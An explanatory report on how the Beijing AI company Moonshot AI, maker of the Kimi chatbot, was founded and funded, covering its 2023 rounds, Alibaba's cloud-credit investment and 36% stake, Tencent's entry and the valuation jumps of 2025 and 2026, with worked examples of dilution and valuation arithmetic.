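# The founding and funding of Moonshot AI

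## How Moonshot AI was founded and who backed it in 2023

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that builds large language models, AI systems that learn to predict text and can then hold a conversation, write code or summarise a document. Its best-known product is the chatbot Kimi. The computer scientist Yang Zhilin started the company in the spring of 2023, and by the summer of 2026 it was among the most valuable private AI companies in China. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

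Outsiders know much less about Moonshot AI's funding than about its models. In September 2026, TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) described an application to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange, but a confidential application does not make the terms of the early rounds public. The public record for 2023 therefore consists of what Yang and one of the investors told journalists, plus figures that journalists attribute to unnamed people or give without a source.

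### Yang Zhilin and his first company

Yang, born in Shantou in 1992, entered Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2011 to study thermodynamics and then switched to computer science, according to Caixin Global. He worked there in the laboratory of Tang Jie, who later co-founded Z.ai, now one of Moonshot's rivals. He completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in four years under Ruslan Salakhutdinov and William Cohen, and interned at Meta and Google Brain during that time. Two papers from 2019, Transformer-XL and XLNet, made him well known among people who work on language models. Transformer-XL was about letting a model take in longer stretches of text, which later became Kimi's selling point.

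Apple tried to recruit Yang. Salakhutdinov told The Wire China that Yang answered, "If I don't do a start up, I will always regret it."

Yang already had a company, Recurrent AI, which he had co-founded in 2016 while still a doctoral student. It made software for sales teams. His partners were Zhang Yutao, a Tsinghua classmate, and Chen Qicong, a Carnegie Mellon alumnus. According to Caixin Global, Recurrent AI raised nearly $100 million from investors that included HongShan (the former Sequoia China), ZhenFund, GSR Ventures and Boyu Capital. HongShan and ZhenFund were also among Moonshot's first backers. GSR and Boyu later joined an arbitration claim over how Yang and Zhang had left Recurrent AI.

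After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yang spent a month or two in the United States around the turn of the year, looking for people to work with. He told Zhang Xiaojun (2024), in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, that building a general-purpose model from scratch took capital and talent, and that neither had previously been available in sufficient quantity. He expected ChatGPT to make both easier to get, because investors and engineers would see what such a model could do. One night he estimated how many users there might be and how much computing a model would need for training and for answering them. He concluded that he had to raise at least $100 million within a few months. He told few people, since hardly anyone would have thought it possible.

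Yang began raising money in February 2023. A year later, he said the opportunity had lasted about a month, since investors had not yet reacted to ChatGPT in January and April would have been too late. This is a founder's account of his own timing, and the investment dates do not fit it very well. One eventual backer first approached him in May. The February start is therefore more credible than the claim that April would have been too late.

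### Who founded it, when, and why the name

Accounts of the founding team differ. Turing Post says Yang invited two people, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin. The Wire China names the same two, adds Zhang Yutao, and says all four men studied at Tsinghua. Caixin Global also calls Zhang a co-founder and the chief technology officer, and describes Zhou as the co-founder responsible for training models. The longer list looks better supported, because Zhang left Recurrent AI with Yang in early 2023 and is a party to the dispute about that departure, which would be odd if he had joined Moonshot later. Zhou and Yang had played in a student rock band called Splay, named after a data structure.

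Sources disagree on whether Moonshot AI was founded in March or April 2023. Zhang Xiaojun gives 1 March. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Secured $1 Billion Investment* (2024) gives April, but another Pandaily article gives March. The only exact registration date, 17 April 2023, comes from aifun.cc, an anonymous web directory that misspells Yang's given name, so the day deserves little weight. Most likely, the founders count from the beginning of March, when they had started raising money and hiring, and the company was legally registered some weeks later.

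The company's Chinese name, Yue Zhi Anmian, means "Dark Side of the Moon", after the Pink Floyd record, which Fortune (2026) calls Yang's favourite album. The company is often said to have launched on the album's fiftieth anniversary. *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out in the United States on 1 March 1973, so the anniversary matches the founding date in Zhang Xiaojun's article to the day, but not a registration in mid-April. The founders either began on the anniversary, by chance or by design, or chose it afterwards as the founding date.

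Yang also gave a more earnest explanation of the name on a podcast, according to aiproem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*. He compared artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) to the far side of the moon, which nobody can see from the ground. The English name stands for something ambitious and difficult, like a lunar landing. "Kimi" is Yang's own English name.

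### How a funding round works

A young company usually raises money by creating new shares and selling them to investors. The two sides first agree on the company's value before the investment, called the pre-money valuation. Adding the investment gives the post-money valuation, and the investor's percentage is the investment divided by the post-money valuation.

In a hypothetical company, the founders hold all 8 million shares. An investor agrees to a pre-money valuation of $40 million, or $5 a share, and invests $10 million for 2 million new shares. The company's post-money valuation is then $50 million, and the investor owns 20%. After a good year, a second investor pays $30 million for another 2.5 million new shares at a pre-money valuation of $120 million, or $12 a share.

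| Holder | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 80%, worth $40 million | 64%, worth $96 million |
| First investor | 20%, worth $10 million | 16%, worth $24 million |
| Second investor | none | 20%, worth $30 million |

The founders and the first investor sold no shares in the second round, but their percentage stakes fell, which is called dilution. This didn't harm them because the price per share more than doubled.

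Investors in such rounds normally receive preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. One common right is to be paid first if somebody buys the company. Suppose the invented company had sold itself for $20 million after its first round. With ordinary shares, the investor's 20% would have brought in $4 million, but with the usual preferred shares, the investor would have taken back the full $10 million and left the rest to the founders. Other preferred rights let investors veto certain decisions, such as a sale or a new issue of shares. It is therefore hard to tell who controls a company from ownership percentages alone, and Moonshot's investors have not published the rights they obtained in 2023.

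An "angel" round is usually a startup's first outside money, and Series A, B and C follow. Investors sometimes fund a round in parts, called tranches, which may close at different times and bring in different investors, so two reporters can easily count the rounds differently.

### The angel round

Moonshot's angel round closed in about June 2023, four months before its October Series A, according to ION Analytics' *Deal focus*. The investors included HongShan, ZhenFund and Monolith Management. HongShan and ZhenFund had already invested in Yang's previous company. Monolith is a newer firm whose co-founder, Cao Xi, used to work at Sequoia China, now called HongShan.

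Press reports put the initial funding at about $60 million, without naming a source. Free Malaysia Today's *Alibaba leads record deal to create US$2.5bil China AI firm* gives the valuation at that point as $300 million, also unsourced. Yang told Zhang Xiaojun that the first round came to less than $100 million, which is consistent with the $60 million figure. Assuming both reported figures are right, the angel investors together bought 20% of the company if the $300 million valuation was post-money, or a little under 17% if it was pre-money. The reports do not specify which it was or how the stake was divided among the funds.

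Accounts of this round differ. Pandaily's *Founder of Moonshot AI Cashed out Tens of Millions of USD* describes an angel round of 2 billion yuan in June 2023 and adds IDG Capital to the investors. That amount, then worth roughly $280 million, cannot be right if Yang's account is correct. Yang also said that Moonshot completed two rounds in 2023 totaling nearly 2 billion yuan, so someone very likely mistook the year's total for the size of the first round. IDG's involvement is less clear, because ION Analytics does not name it but ends its list of investors with "among others".

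AI Technology Review's *The Rise of Moonshot from the Perspective of China's LLMs* dates the first round to April 2023, just after the split from Recurrent AI, and counts four rounds in Moonshot's first year. In February 2024, Yang counted three, including the one then under way. Both counts can be correct if the magazine treated the two tranches of the Series A as separate rounds. The April date may be when the first round was agreed and the June date when it was completed, though no source confirms this.

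### Meituan's fund and the Series A

By the autumn of 2023, Chinese investors had become less keen on companies building their own large models. Zhu Xiaohu, managing partner of GSR Ventures, was saying he would invest only in applications of such models. He worried that the companies building them might never find a product customers would pay for, however much money and staff they used. When Zhang Xiaojun told Yang that people were saying nobody would fund these companies any more, Yang replied that Moonshot had closed a funding round in the second half of the year.

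That round was the Series A, in October 2023. Long-Z Investments, also known as Longzhu Capital, led the first of its two tranches. Long-Z is the investment arm of Meituan, China's largest food delivery company. Lanchi Ventures, a Chinese venture capital firm, joined it as the other new investor.

None of these accounts gives a size or valuation for the Series A, but its size can be estimated from the 2023 totals. Yang's figure of nearly 2 billion yuan converts to a little under $280 million. Liao (2024), in *Moonshot AI Secures Over USD 1 Billion*, puts the total at more than $200 million, without a source. Liao's article needs some care because it values the company in early 2024 at $25 billion, where every other report has $2.5 billion, but its 2023 total is consistent with Yang's. Subtracting about $60 million for the angel round leaves between $140 million and $220 million for the Series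 A, which would make it at least twice the size of the first round.

Zhang Xiaojun's article reports that Moonshot had raised about 9 billion yuan in total by February 2024, including a third round of just over $1 billion, or a bit more than 7 billion yuan. Subtracting that round leaves an amount close to the total Yang gave for 2023. This is only a rough check, and it is not independent because both totals appear in the same article.

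Long-Z's stake in the company cannot be calculated without a valuation. Free Malaysia Today said that Moonshot's valuation had risen eight-fold by February 2024, but that figure compares the February valuation with the first round's, so it does not help establish the valuation at the Series A.

Long-Z has explained why it invested in Moonshot. Wang Xinyu, the partner in charge, had previously invested in chip designers and self-driving companies, and after joining Long-Z in 2021 built a team of people from Chinese AI start-ups. Wang told ION Analytics that the firm approached Moonshot as soon as Yang opened the company to outside investors in May 2023. At the time, Moonshot had 20 employees and no language model, but Wang was impressed by Yang's "exceptional grasp of AI, robust academic foundation ...". Long-Z also suggested people for Moonshot to hire before investing, which Yang cited as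 a reason to want the firm as a shareholder.

Wang gave the interview in the spring of 2024, after the valuation had jumped, and investors whose bets have succeeded tend to remember their reasons as better than they were. But Long-Z did invest in Yang, his team and a plan before the public had tried a product. Moonshot launched its first model, with the chatbot Kimi, only after the Series A was complete.

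Wang also thought a start-up could compete with China's big technology companies if it worked on the model and the product together. Many people expected the big companies to win in language models because they had the money, the engineers and the computers. Wang thought Moonshot did not have to beat OpenAI at everything, as long as it was better at particular things. Kimi's first such advantage was that it could read 200,000 Chinese characters at once.

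Meituan's investment arm, Long-Z, became a shareholder before Alibaba did, though many accounts reverse the order. Long-Z joined the Series A in October 2023, and Alibaba led the next round in February 2024. Free Malaysia Today, citing people familiar with the deal, lists Meituan's investment arm among the "previous backers" whom Alibaba joined. The order is easy to mistake because Meituan also appears in reports of later rounds. Liao and Pandaily both name it as an investor alongside Alibaba in the February 2024 round, and Bloomberg's *Kimi chatbot maker Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round* reports that its venture arm led a round of about $2 billion in May 2026.

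## Alibaba's 2024 investment and its 36% stake

In February 2024, Moonshot raised roughly $1 billion, at that time the largest single round for a Chinese AI start-up. Most of the money came from Alibaba, the e-commerce group that also runs China's largest public cloud business. Free Malaysia Today, citing people familiar with the deal, put the valuation at about $2.5 billion. Moonshot declined to comment on the figures.

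Reports agree that Alibaba led the round but disagree on who co-led it. Free Malaysia Today names Monolith, which confirmed that it took part but gave no details. South China Morning Post's *Chinese start-up Moonshot AI raises US$1 billion in funding round* names HongShan. The disagreement matters little for ownership, because Alibaba's roughly $800 million left only about $200 million for all the other investors. Meituan's investment arm also joined. Xiaohongshu, a social media company, sometimes appears in lists of the round's investors, but its participation is less certain. Futu's *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, a reprint of a May 2024 Financial Times article, says Xiaohongshu was offering AI start-ups promotion on its platform in exchange for equity, but does not connect these offers with Moonshot.

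### What Alibaba disclosed

Alibaba invested about $0.8 billion in Moonshot in the year to 31 March 2024 for preferred shares amounting to about 36% of the company, according to Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report*. The audited accounts in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) repeat both figures and add the amount in yuan, about 5.9 billion. Because a listed company is answerable for such statements, the evidence for this purchase is much stronger than for anything about Moonshot's 2023 rounds.

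The 36% stake doesn't quite fit the $2.5 billion valuation reported in the press. At that valuation, Alibaba's $0.8 billion would have bought 32% of Moonshot, whereas paying $0.8 billion for 36% values the company at $2.2 billion. The Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Becomes Major Shareholder in 'China's OpenAI' Moonshot* calculated the $2.2 billion figure at the time and called it similar to the earlier reports. The two valuations are similar enough for most purposes, but the difference of four percentage points was worth $100 million at the reported price, and rounding cannot account for all of it. Even if Alibaba paid $0.85 billion for 35.5%, the most favourable reading of the rounded numbers, the company would be worth just under $2.4 billion.

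Given Alibaba's disclosed 36% stake, the $2.5 billion valuation reported in the press must have been post-money. If that figure had been pre-money, Moonshot would have been worth $3.5 billion after the round, and Alibaba's money would have bought only 23%.

Alibaba has not explained the remaining gap, so any explanation is inference. The percentage may date from a moment when Alibaba had paid and the other investors had not. Taking the 36% and the $2.5 billion as exact, the round would have gone like this:

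| Stage | Value of the company | Alibaba's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | $1.42 billion | none |
| After Alibaba's $0.8 billion | $2.22 billion | 36% |
| After $0.28 billion from the others | $2.5 billion | 32% |

Choosing a suitable amount for the other investors can reconcile almost any two figures. It is plausible here because the amount needed brings the whole round to $1.08 billion, and Zhang Xiaojun's interview article gave the round's size as just over $1 billion.

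Alibaba may instead have bought its shares in several purchases at different prices. Its report gives "a total" for the year, which is consistent with this. For example, if $700 million bought 28% at the full valuation, the other $100 million must have bought 8%, at half the price. An investor might get that discount by buying early or from an existing shareholder who wanted cash. But the timing explanation needs fewer assumptions.

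### Payment in computing time

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the deal, reported that just under half of Alibaba's $800 million investment took the form of cloud credits, which Moonshot could spend only on Alibaba's computing services. The rest, a little over $400 million, was presumably cash.

Microsoft and Amazon had made similar deals with American start-ups, Microsoft most famously with OpenAI. In those deals, the investor provides cash that the start-up agrees to spend on training and running its models on the investor's cloud.

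Moonshot issued Alibaba shares for the full price of the investment but never received the money behind the cloud credits. One person told the Financial Times that this money sat in escrow, where funds are held until agreed conditions are met, and that Alibaba could count it as incoming revenue. Moonshot then used Alibaba's servers without paying from its own bank account. The person did not say when the money left escrow. Alibaba's general accounting policy is to defer cloud revenue until it has provided the service, so it probably recorded the revenue gradually as Moonshot used the servers.

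Alibaba therefore recorded sales that were paid for with its own money. This was not secret or necessarily improper, since Moonshot needed the computing and Alibaba supplied it, but it makes the cloud business's growth harder to interpret. The credits were worth about 2.9 billion yuan. In the year to March 2025, revenue at Alibaba's cloud division rose by 11.7 billion yuan, to 118 billion. If Moonshot had used all its credits in that year, they would account for about a quarter of the increase. That is the most Moonshot's credits could have contributed, and neither company has published how quickly it used them. Moonshot was also only one of several start-ups that Alibaba was backing.

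### What each side gained

Moonshot wanted access to Alibaba's chips. Companies train large models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them designed by Nvidia, and the United States restricts the sale of the most advanced ones to China, so even a Chinese start-up with $400 million could not simply order what it wanted. "Providing compute is actually more valuable than cash," one Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times, adding that Alibaba had a cluster of 10,000 GPUs and that access to such a cluster was very hard to get.

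Alibaba had reasons to hurry. It had bought large numbers of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, weakened versions made for the Chinese market, before the US tightened its export rules. Those chips would lose value once Nvidia released its next generation, which Alibaba would not be allowed to buy. Alibaba's cloud business had also averaged only single-digit quarterly growth since 2022. In November 2023 Alibaba cancelled a plan to list the cloud business separately, citing the chip restrictions, and the group's chief executive, Eddie Wu, took direct charge of it. Lending out ageing chips in exchange for a third of a promising AI company was a good use for them. The credits also cost Alibaba less than their face value, because it already owned the hardware.

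Moonshot may have lost out on the price of the computing. During the previous wave of Chinese AI investment, which peaked between 2017 and 2019, foreign investors such as Tiger Global and SoftBank competed with China's internet companies for deals. By 2024, worsening relations between Beijing and Washington and a slump in Chinese venture capital had left start-ups with fewer alternative investors. One person with knowledge of the deals said that start-ups therefore had less power to negotiate cloud prices.

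When an investor pays for shares with cloud credits, the value of the investment depends on the price of computing. Suppose Alibaba charges $2 for an hour on one GPU. Credits worth $400 million would then cover 10,000 GPUs running continuously for about two years and three months. At $2.50 an hour, they would last about one year and ten months. Moonshot would have given up the same number of shares either way, so a higher cloud price has the same effect as a lower valuation, but the headline figure doesn't reflect it. The actual prices are unknown, and so is whether the contract fixed them in advance. If Alibaba charged Moonshot more than other large customers paid, the true valuation was below both $2.5 billion and $2.2 billion.

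Still, few start-ups in Moonshot's position would have refused Alibaba's investment. The company had launched its chatbot only a few months earlier and needed a lot of computing power soon. Cash from a venture fund would not have met that need, at least not in China.

### A shareholder with a rival model

Within about a year, Alibaba took stakes in four Chinese model developers: Moonshot, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. Wu personally oversaw all four investments, according to people familiar with the matter. A manager at one Alibaba-backed start-up told the Financial Times about an industry joke that anyone who wanted to invest in Chinese AI should just buy Alibaba shares, as if they were a fund tracking the sector.

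Alibaba is a strategic investor, an operating company that invests partly to benefit its own business. That is why it could back four competitors at once without knowing which would win. Each needed computing power, and Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, was already saying that half of China's generative AI companies ran on Alibaba's cloud.

The shares have also paid off, at least on paper. According to KrASIA's *Has Alibaba’s AI bets started to meet the revenue test?*, gains on AI holdings including MiniMax and Z.ai helped lift Alibaba's net interest and investment income to 87.5 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, more than four times the previous year's.

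Alibaba also owned a fifth competitor outright. When it invested in Moonshot, it was developing its own family of models, Tongyi Qianwen, or Qwen. By the spring of 2025 it had released more than 200 Qwen models for anyone to download, and Alibaba Group's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2025) describes Qwen as the largest such family in the world. At first Qwen was mostly a product for developers and businesses, while Kimi was an app for the public. That distinction ended in November 2025, when Alibaba launched the Qwen app, a personal assistant linked to its shopping, travel and payment services. Alibaba gave two reasons for a steep rise in its marketing costs that year, one of which was winning users for the app.

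Alibaba profits when Kimi does well, through its shares in Moonshot and the cloud fees Moonshot pays it, but loses when Kimi takes users from Qwen. The obvious danger for Moonshot is in the cloud contract, because Alibaba could favour its own researchers if it is short of good chips.

Later reports do not suggest that Alibaba gave Moonshot too little computing power. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Kimi had overtaken Qwen on important performance measures although the two teams had similar training resources, and that this had disappointed some Alibaba employees. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei's competing chip platform both supported Kimi K3 from the day Moonshot released it that month, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). Alibaba has a motive to treat Kimi decently because a cloud company earns money from customers who run popular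 models, whoever made them. That motive would weaken if the Qwen app and Kimi competed more directly for the same users.

### Alibaba's chips and Kimi K3

The same Bloomberg report gives the most specific account of what Alibaba was supplying by 2026. According to Rooprai's summary for Reuters, Moonshot had an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, which provided a key portion of the computing behind the Kimi models. The chips were from the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. Alibaba expected its portfolio companies to use its cloud.

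According to The Next Web, several of Bloomberg's sources said the agreement was specifically for H200s, the most powerful Hopper chips. Alibaba told Reuters that the claim about H200s was "completely groundless". It did not deny that Moonshot was using 20,000 of its chips and declined to say which kind. Reuters could not confirm the report.

Both sides could be partly right. The H800s that Alibaba bought before the American rules tightened are also Hopper chips, so a large Hopper cluster doesn't have to contain any H200s. That would fit Alibaba's denial and most of Bloomberg's account, and would mean the sources were wrong about the chip model. But this is a guess, and a narrowly worded denial is weak evidence about anything it doesn't explicitly cover. It is also unclear where the chips are, which matters legally because Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips from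 foreign owners abroad and then leased the capacity to customers at home.

Alibaba was not Moonshot's only supplier of computing power. Semafor relayed a report that Moonshot had combined capacity from several cloud providers to develop Kimi K3, and Bloomberg's sources said it could access Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. In the autumn the company reportedly looked to Europe as well. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, noted on 6 November that American law did not then stop cloud companies from selling computing to Chinese customers. Four days later Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, covered another Bloomberg report, on a deal to rent 32 servers containing banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot disputes the documents behind that report. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so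 even if the documents are genuine, the deal covered only about 256 chips, a tiny fraction of the number in the Alibaba cluster.

The United States closed the gap in its law that month with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Information reported in *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week Washington announced the rule.

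The rule's effect on the Alibaba cluster depends partly on where the chips are. In 2024 Alibaba had Nvidia chips in data centres in China and Southeast Asia. Washington presumably has less control over chips that Alibaba bought lawfully and installed in China years ago than over capacity abroad. The indirect effect may matter more, because a company that can no longer rent from Indonesia or Europe depends more on domestic suppliers, of which Alibaba is the largest. According to the Financial Times, Moonshot was already in a poor position to bargain on price in 2024, and its position has probably worsened.

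### The stake since 2024

Alibaba's fiscal 2026 report gives no newer percentage for Moonshot. The relevant note covers the three years to March 2026 and lists only the original purchase. The report does give Alibaba's current share of Ant Group, the payments company, which it names as Alibaba's only "significant investment". The 36% is therefore a figure for early 2024, and quoting it as today's stake assumes that Alibaba bought enough new shares in every later round to avoid dilution. The note appears under the heading of significant transactions, so it may omit small purchases, but it gives no evidence of any.

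Alibaba holds preferred shares in Moonshot and, according to its accounts, values them using a method called the measurement alternative. It carries the shares at what it paid, writes them down if they lose value, and adjusts the figure when somebody pays a different price for the same or similar Moonshot shares. A company with more than a third of another's ordinary shares would normally use the equity method, recording its proportion of the other company's profits and losses every year. Under the measurement alternative, Moonshot's annual losses do not pass directly into Alibaba's results, but a new funding round at a higher valuation can produce a gain.

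In the year to March 2026, Alibaba recorded upward adjustments of 39.4 billion yuan across all the private holdings it values this way, up from 8.3 billion the year before. Moonshot's Series C round fell within that year and may account for some of the increase, but Alibaba does not break down the total by company.

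## From Tencent's entry in 2024 to the rounds of 2025 and 2026

In August 2024 Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat and competes with Alibaba in cloud computing, joined a Moonshot funding round of a little over $300 million. According to TechNode, which calls it the Series B, the other investors included Gaorong Capital, a Chinese venture firm, and Alibaba, which had already invested in Moonshot.

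TechNode gives a post-money valuation of $3 billion, but the $3.3 billion in other reports is probably right. Before the deal, a person involved in the discussions told The Information that Moonshot was seeking money at a pre-money valuation of $3 billion. Adding the $300 million investment gives $3.3 billion, so TechNode appears to have reported the pre-money valuation as post-money. The same person put Alibaba's earlier round at about $1.5 billion pre-money, which agrees with the $2.5 billion post-money figure for that deal. The person was describing talks, however, so the final price could have been slightly lower.

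The talks may also explain why sources give different dates for Tencent's investment. 金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026) dates Tencent's round to May 2024, about when the negotiations seem to have been under way.

### Tencent's stake and motives

Neither company has published how much of the $300 million came from Tencent. If Tencent had supplied all of it at a post-money valuation of $3.3 billion, it would have received about 9% of Moonshot. At least one other investor took part, so Tencent's stake from this round was smaller. Tencent later bought more shares, also in undisclosed amounts.

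Explanations of why Tencent invested are mostly guesswork. The Information described Tencent and Alibaba as technology giants with large cloud operations, and a start-up that trains models is a good cloud customer. Tencent may also not have wanted Alibaba to be Moonshot's only big technology backer. It is unknown whether Tencent paid partly in cloud credits, as Alibaba had.

Like Alibaba, Tencent has not backed Moonshot exclusively. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (October 2026) described Tencent and the battery maker CATL as leading a round of at least 80 billion yuan for DeepSeek, Moonshot's best-known Chinese rival.

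### Sixteen months without a round

Moonshot's next round came at the very end of 2025. The company had spent much of 2024 advertising Kimi against much richer competitors such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Then in January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model, and DeepSeek's free app overtook Kimi with hardly any advertising. This was awkward for Moonshot, whose case to investors had rested partly on Kimi's growing audience. It cut its marketing sharply and concentrated on its models. In July 2025 it released K2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its parameters and run it.

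In the first half of 2025, then, Moonshot had less to show new investors than a year earlier. Investors in Yang's previous company had also filed an arbitration claim against him and a co-founder in November 2024, which probably made Moonshot less attractive. But there is no good evidence that Moonshot tried to raise money and failed, and it may not have needed any.

A rough calculation supports that second explanation. Before the Series C, Moonshot had raised about $1.7 billion, of which a little under $400 million was Alibaba cloud credits and about $1.3 billion was cash. At the end of 2025, Yang said the company had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash. That is more than the cash it had raised before the Series C, so his figure must include at least part of that round's $500 million. If it includes the whole round, Moonshot had about $900 million left beforehand and had used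 up only about $400 million of its investors' cash in nearly three years. Alibaba's credits presumably paid for much of the computing, and sales covered some of the other costs.

### The Series C

The Chinese business outlet LatePost reported the Series C on 31 December 2025, citing an internal letter Yang wrote that day. South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round*, which relays the report, puts the round at $500 million and the valuation at $4.3 billion. IDG Capital led with $150 million, and existing shareholders Alibaba and Tencent took part. Other reports also list Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of Meituan, as a participant. Moonshot declined to comment.

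腾讯财经's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*, which quotes the letter, reports that Yang confirmed the $500 million and the cash balance. Both figures are therefore company statements, though made to staff and not to the public. IDG's share and the valuation are less well supported because they come from press reports.

An earlier report supports the $4.3 billion valuation. In October 2025 the press reported that Moonshot was raising $600 million at $3.8 billion pre-money, or $4.4 billion post-money. Subtracting the $500 million raised from $4.3 billion also leaves $3.8 billion. The pre-money valuation apparently stayed the same between October and December, and Moonshot raised $100 million less than first reported.

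At that price, Moonshot's existing shares were worth only about 15% more than they had been sixteen months earlier, when Tencent's round valued the company at $3.3 billion. But Yang wrote in his letter that overseas revenue from the API, through which developers pay to use Kimi models in their own software, had quadrupled between September and November, after the release of K2 and its successor, K2 Thinking. He did not give the starting figure. He also wrote that Moonshot could raise more from private investors than on the stock market, which proved correct, and that it was "in no rush for an IPO in the short term".

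### What the rounds did to Alibaba's 36%

Alibaba reported its stake in its accounts only for early 2024, but later rounds would have diluted it if Alibaba bought no more shares. In August 2024, the new money was $0.3 billion, or 9.1% of the company's $3.3 billion valuation, so every existing holder kept 90.9% of its previous percentage. In the Series C, the new money was 11.6% of the valuation. The table also shows the result if Alibaba actually held 32% after all the February 2024 investors had paid, which seems quite possible.

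| After the round of | Starting from 36% | Starting from 32% |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 36% | 32% |
| August 2024 | 32.7% | 29.1% |
| December 2025 | 28.9% | 25.7% |

Alibaba's real percentage is probably higher than these results, because it reportedly joined both rounds. To keep a 36% stake, it would have had to buy 36% of each round, or about $108 million of the first and $180 million of the second. It would be odd for Alibaba to have spent that much in the second round, because IDG led it and paid less. Alibaba therefore probably bought some shares, but not enough to keep its percentage. Any shares that Moonshot issued to employees, which reports of funding rounds don't include, would have diluted Alibaba further.

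### The rounds of 2026

Moonshot's valuation rose more than tenfold in the first nine months of 2026. None of the figures below comes from a filing or a public company statement.

| Reported in | Money | Valuation | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Over $700 million | $10 billion to $12 billion | Press reports agree roughly, but not on whether this is pre-money or post-money |
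| March | Up to $1 billion sought | $18 billion | Weak: reports differ on how many deals there were and when |
| May | About $2 billion | $20 billion post-money | Fairly good: several outlets agree and name the investors |
| July | $3.5 billion | $31.5 billion pre-money, $35 billion post-money | Fairly good: unnamed people, but several outlets and the sums agree |
| August to October | Not reported | $50 billion, at first described as pre-money | Mixed: unnamed people, and some disagreement about completion |

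Chinese outlets give these rounds different letters, so dates identify them more reliably. Headlines on *月之暗面*, DoNews' page of Moonshot coverage, name Alibaba and Tencent as backers in February. Long-Z, the Meituan fund that had first invested in 2023, led the May round. The state-owned telephone company China Mobile, the private equity firm CPE and a fund linked to Tsinghua University also took part.

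In early May DoNews reported that Moonshot had raised more than $3.9 billion in the previous half year. The Series C, the February round and the May round add up to about $3.2 billion, so Moonshot must have raised roughly $700 million in some other deal, somewhat less than it was seeking in March. The May investors seem to have paid about the price under discussion in March, since an $18 billion pre-money valuation plus $2 billion makes $20 billion.

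Moonshot had launched its July round by 8 June at $30 billion pre-money, according to TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026), and it did not release Kimi K3 until 16 July. The dates therefore do not support the common claim that K3 explains the July valuation. K3 probably had more effect on the amount raised. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that the company had wanted $1 billion to $2 billion and took $3.5 billion. The valuation then jumped to $50 billion within days, apparently because of K3.

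腾讯财经 describes the change from $4.3 billion to $50 billion as a twelvefold rise, but part of that is the cash that new investors put in. The return for an investor who bought only at the Series C depends on the price per share, which rises only when a round's pre-money valuation is above the previous round's post-money valuation. May's post-money valuation was $20 billion and July's pre-money valuation was $31.5 billion, so the share price rose by a little under 60% between those rounds. Compounding these increases across all the rounds gives a gain of between eight and nine times over nine months, depending on how one reads the February and March figures.

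If Alibaba had bought nothing after February 2024, these rounds would have reduced its 36% stake to about 21% by the end of July 2026. At the July price, a 21% stake was worth over $7 billion, compared with the $0.8 billion Alibaba originally paid. Its actual stake is probably higher than 21%, but is unlikely to still be 36%. Maintaining 36% just through February 2026 would have cost Alibaba over $500 million, and the note on significant transactions in its accounts to March 2026 lists no such purchases.

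### Whether the $50 billion round closed

By 29 July, Moonshot was approaching investors about a last private round before its planned stock market listing. A week later, 凤凰网's *月之暗面Kimi启动Pre-IPO融资，估值达500亿美元* (2026) reported the terms, citing someone who follows Moonshot's deals. Investors had to pay by 15 August, and only institutions managing at least $500 million could become direct shareholders. The article estimated that Moonshot would raise nearly $6 billion if it sold the customary 10%.

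The deadline evidently slipped. On 3 September, China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) still described the round as ongoing. On 6 October, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had completed it, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026). Moonshot did not answer a request for comment made during a national holiday. A one-line item published the same morning, 东方财富网's *月之暗面据悉即将完成IPO前融资 估值将达500亿美元* (2026), said the company was about to complete the round. It gives the same valuation and listing date as the Bloomberg report, so it may be a hasty version of that report.

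The round most likely closed by early October, but no figure has come out for how much it raised. The nearly $6 billion was an estimate based on a rule of thumb. Reports in July and September gave the $50 billion valuation as pre-money, which would make Moonshot worth about $55 billion after selling 10%, but the October reports gave only "about $50 billion".

Middlemen who sell access to a popular funding round benefit from making demand sound high. Moonshot seems to have had trouble with them. After the June round opened, DoNews reported a notice in which the company said it had authorised nobody else to raise money or sell shares on its behalf, and that existing shareholders needed its approval to transfer their shares.

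### The price compared with revenue

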